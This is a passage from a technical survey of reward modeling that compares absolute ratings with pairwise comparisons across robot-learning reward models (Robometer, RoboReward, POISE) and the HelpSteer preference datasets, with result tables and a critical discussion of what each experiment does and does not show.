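A preference strength still describes only the difference between two answers. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could also make one absolute judgement, that both answers were too poor to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left those judgements out of the training data. For an agent early in training, that judgement might be both the most common and the most informative.

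### One model trained on both

Robometer, a model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, learns directly from both kinds of label. It starts from a 4-billion-parameter VLM and has three outputs: the progress at each frame of a video, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The training loss is the sum of the three outputs' losses.

The comparisons make it possible to use failed attempts. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress label of frame t is t/T. No such rule works for a failed attempt, where the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. A failed attempt is still worse than a successful one at the same task, so the pair has a label. The program makes more pairs by matching a video with the instruction for a different task, or by playing part of a demonstration backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work.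 Nobody has to judge these pairs by hand. The dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, many of them failures.

The time-based progress labels are a crude form of rating. In an eight-frame video of a robot opening a drawer, the fourth frame is labeled 0.5 even if the arm has not yet touched the handle. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that such labels can reflect elapsed time rather than progress.

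Liang and colleagues measured what the comparisons add. The table shows how well the final progress score ranked attempts from failed to partly successful to successful (Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect), and the average difference in score between successful and failed attempts. The first two columns are for robot scenes not in the training data, and the last is for a separate test in simulation.

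| Training | Rank correlation, new scenes | Success minus failure, new scenes | Rank correlation, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Comparisons helped even before the failed attempts were included. On the new scenes, the score's rise during a successful video was already close to perfectly steady, and comparisons made almost no difference to it. A model trained only on successes can learn that later frames score higher without learning what failure looks like.

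The benefit must come through the shared network, because Robometer predicts the preference as a separate output instead of computing it from the difference between two progress scores. The loss doesn't force the two outputs to agree, so Robometer could give video A a higher progress score than video B and still predict that B is preferred.

RoboReward, released earlier in 2026, learned from ratings alone. It comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and gives a whole trajectory a progress score from 1 to 5. To obtain examples of failure, its developers had other VLMs write instructions that a video does not fulfil. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, Robometer's rank correlation on the new scenes was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the 4-billion version of RoboReward and 0.47 for the 8-billion version. This advantage was modest, but Robometer's correlation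 rose to 0.64 with the full dataset.

They also used the two models to train a real robot arm, starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of attempts at a simple task, and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%. On a two-stage task, the figures were 70% and 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain part of the first gap (17 successes against 11) but is unlikely to explain the second. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode as if it had succeeded. Robometer had trained on wrong-instruction pairs meant to prevent this error. But it also had more data, a reward for every frame and a separate output for success, so the robot results do not isolate the effect of comparisons.

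### Three separate models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of an 8-billion-parameter VLM, each to make a different judgement. One rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one decides whether the task is complete, and one compares the current image with an earlier one, giving 1 if the current image is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. They used each model's output as the reward for improving the same robot policy in simulation, then used the sum of all three. The table shows the mean success rate and its standard deviation over five evaluation seeds.

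| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| Comparison | 56.6% ± 1.2 |
| Completion | 57.0% ± 2.2 |
| Progress | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% ± 1.9 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |

Wu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that it is better to choose one kind of reward to suit the purpose than to add them up. The differences are small and each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking is uncertain. One plausible reason the sum does badly is that the three rewards have different ranges, and the comparison has the widest. Suppose the robot has opened the drawer and holds still. Progress and completion both give 1, but the third model has to choose between two almost identical images because it has no option for a tie. If it chooses arbitrarily, its reward switches between -1 and 1, so the total jumps between 1 and 3 even though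 the robot hasn't moved. The averaged reward that Chen and colleagues used in Minecraft may have avoided this problem because its progress part was 0 when the model wasn't confident.

The comparison model is also slow. It writes out its reasoning and takes about 7 seconds per query, while the progress model takes 0.36.

In the same simulation, a policy trained with Robometer reached 57.4% and one trained with RoboReward's larger version reached 53.4%. Liang and colleagues found the same order. However, the Robometer policy scored less than two points above the starting policy and slightly below the policy trained with the progress model, which was trained without comparisons.

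### Correcting ratings with comparisons

If a dataset contains both ratings and comparisons, some will conflict, and training on both then pushes the reward model in opposite directions. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues resolve these conflicts before training by changing the ratings. Their method, POISE (Preference-Ordered Isotonic Score Editing), minimizes the total squared change in the scores while ensuring that no item scores lower than one the comparisons rank below it.

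In their example, four trajectories have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3. The correction takes four steps:

1. According to the comparisons, the order from worst to best is trajectory 2, trajectory 4, trajectory 1, trajectory 3. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5.
2. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round. The program replaces both with their average, which gives 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5.
3. It rounds to whole numbers, with halves going up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.
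4. Back in the original order, the scores are 3, 1, 5 and 3.

Only the first trajectory's score has changed, from 2 to 3. It now has the same score as the fourth, although the comparisons rank the first higher. POISE does not count this tie as a conflict, because a conflict exists only if the winner of a comparison has a lower score than the loser.

Editing the scores reduced the share of conflicting pairs in the training data from 20.15% to 0%. The method guarantees this drop, so it isn't evidence that the new scores are more accurate. Giving every trajectory a 3 would also remove every conflict. Part of the evidence for accuracy is a theorem that the edited scores, before rounding, are at least as close to the true scores as the old ones were, provided the comparisons give the right order.

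Rounding can undo the improvement. Suppose the true scores in the example are 2, 1, 5 and 2, and the first trajectory is slightly better than the fourth even though both score 2. The correction then increases the number of scores that are wrong by one point from one to two. Wang, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can add a small error and suggest searching directly for the best whole-number scores instead.

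The larger risk is that the comparisons are wrong. They matched human judgments better than the scores did, but irrelevant features can still sway them. If a VLM consistently prefers videos in which the arm moves smoothly, POISE changes the scores to match that preference, which removes the disagreement that could have revealed it. The method also needs comparisons that don't form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Fewer than 1% of groups here contained cycles, because no group had more than three items, and experts relabelled the groups that did.

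The test measured how often a trained model's scores agreed with its own comparisons. All the models in the table have 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Agreement between scores and comparisons | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (scores only) | 57.26% | 67.83 |
| Scores and comparisons, uncorrected | 64.81% | 77.09 |
| Comparisons and the scores POISE left unchanged | 67.08% | 76.59 |
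| The same, then reinforcement learning on the changed scores | 71.90% | 77.96 |

About half of the 14.6-point gain over RoboReward came from training on both ratings and comparisons, and the other half came from the correction and the extra training stage that used it. The correction improved consistency much more than accuracy, which rose by less than one point over the uncorrected data. The remaining 28% disagreement is not comparable with the 0% in the training data, because the test uses the stricter TrustJudge measure, which also counts ties in the scores.

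RoboReward was weak mainly at comparing videos. Its 8-billion-parameter version rated progress more accurately than the corrected model of the same size (77.95 against 75.59 out of 100), but it chose the right video in only 61% of pairs, against the corrected model's 81%. Therefore, if an agent's training needs only scores, the case for adding comparisons is weaker than the overall figures suggest.

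Wang, Zhan and colleagues also used the corrected 4-billion-parameter model and RoboReward to improve a system that generates videos of robot tasks. Three people compared the videos, and a majority favoured those from the corrected model in about 69% of 68 pairs. The comparison did not test whether the corrected rewards train a robot better.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

White and colleagues suggested starting with ratings and adding comparisons later to refine the reward. The ratings would separate failure from success, and the comparisons would then order segments within the same class. More skewed ratings leave more pairs for the comparisons to order. With a 90/8/2 split, for example, both segments have the same rating in about four fifths of all pairs.

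*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows that comparisons can add information about answers with the same rating. Annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale and then compared them. The ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

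Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then compared three ways to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model: regression on the ratings, Bradley–Terry losses on the preferences, and regression followed by a Bradley–Terry loss. They report RewardBench scores from October 2024, when the best of these models led the public ranking.

| Loss | Preferences only | Ratings first, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
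| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 and the best preference-only model scored 92.7, so neither format was clearly better. Starting from the ratings-trained model improved all three Bradley–Terry models, but only the scaled version scored higher than the ratings-only model, by 0.7 points or roughly 20 of the benchmark's questions. The combined model also learned from more labels, which may explain part of its small lead.

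The researchers also filtered the preferences strictly. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar answers, then dropped pairs where these still varied widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also removed many of the close pairs that comparisons within a class are supposed to settle.

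The follow-up work, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, dropped the two stages and started its conventional reward models from a general-purpose Llama model instead of one trained on ratings. The researchers also trained models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it, and found that these had to start from a model that could already reason.

The image reward model that Bai and colleagues released in October 2026 did use this order, with about 48,000 scored examples followed by about 4,000 pairs. They found that the scored examples raised accuracy on four benchmarks of preferences between images by 6 to 34 percentage points, and the pairs added another 1 to 5. However, the ranking within each pair came from rewards instead of fresh comparisons. The pairs may therefore have held no new information about the images, and the extra accuracy may have come from a training method that makes the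 model sensitive to small differences.

Both tests measured how well a reward model predicts preferences between finished answers or images, where good examples are plentiful from the start. An agent that learns by trial and error needs to know early on which "bad" segments are better than others, so delaying comparisons could slow its learning. One compromise is to collect ratings throughout and compare equally rated segments only if the teacher is allowed to answer "no difference".

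The RbRL and Bradley–Terry losses would fit together fairly well. The RbRL loss doesn't fix the unit of the reward, so a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs within a class could set it without conflict, though the zero point would remain undetermined. With a high k, the comparisons could also spread out the returns within a class, but a low k would counteract this.
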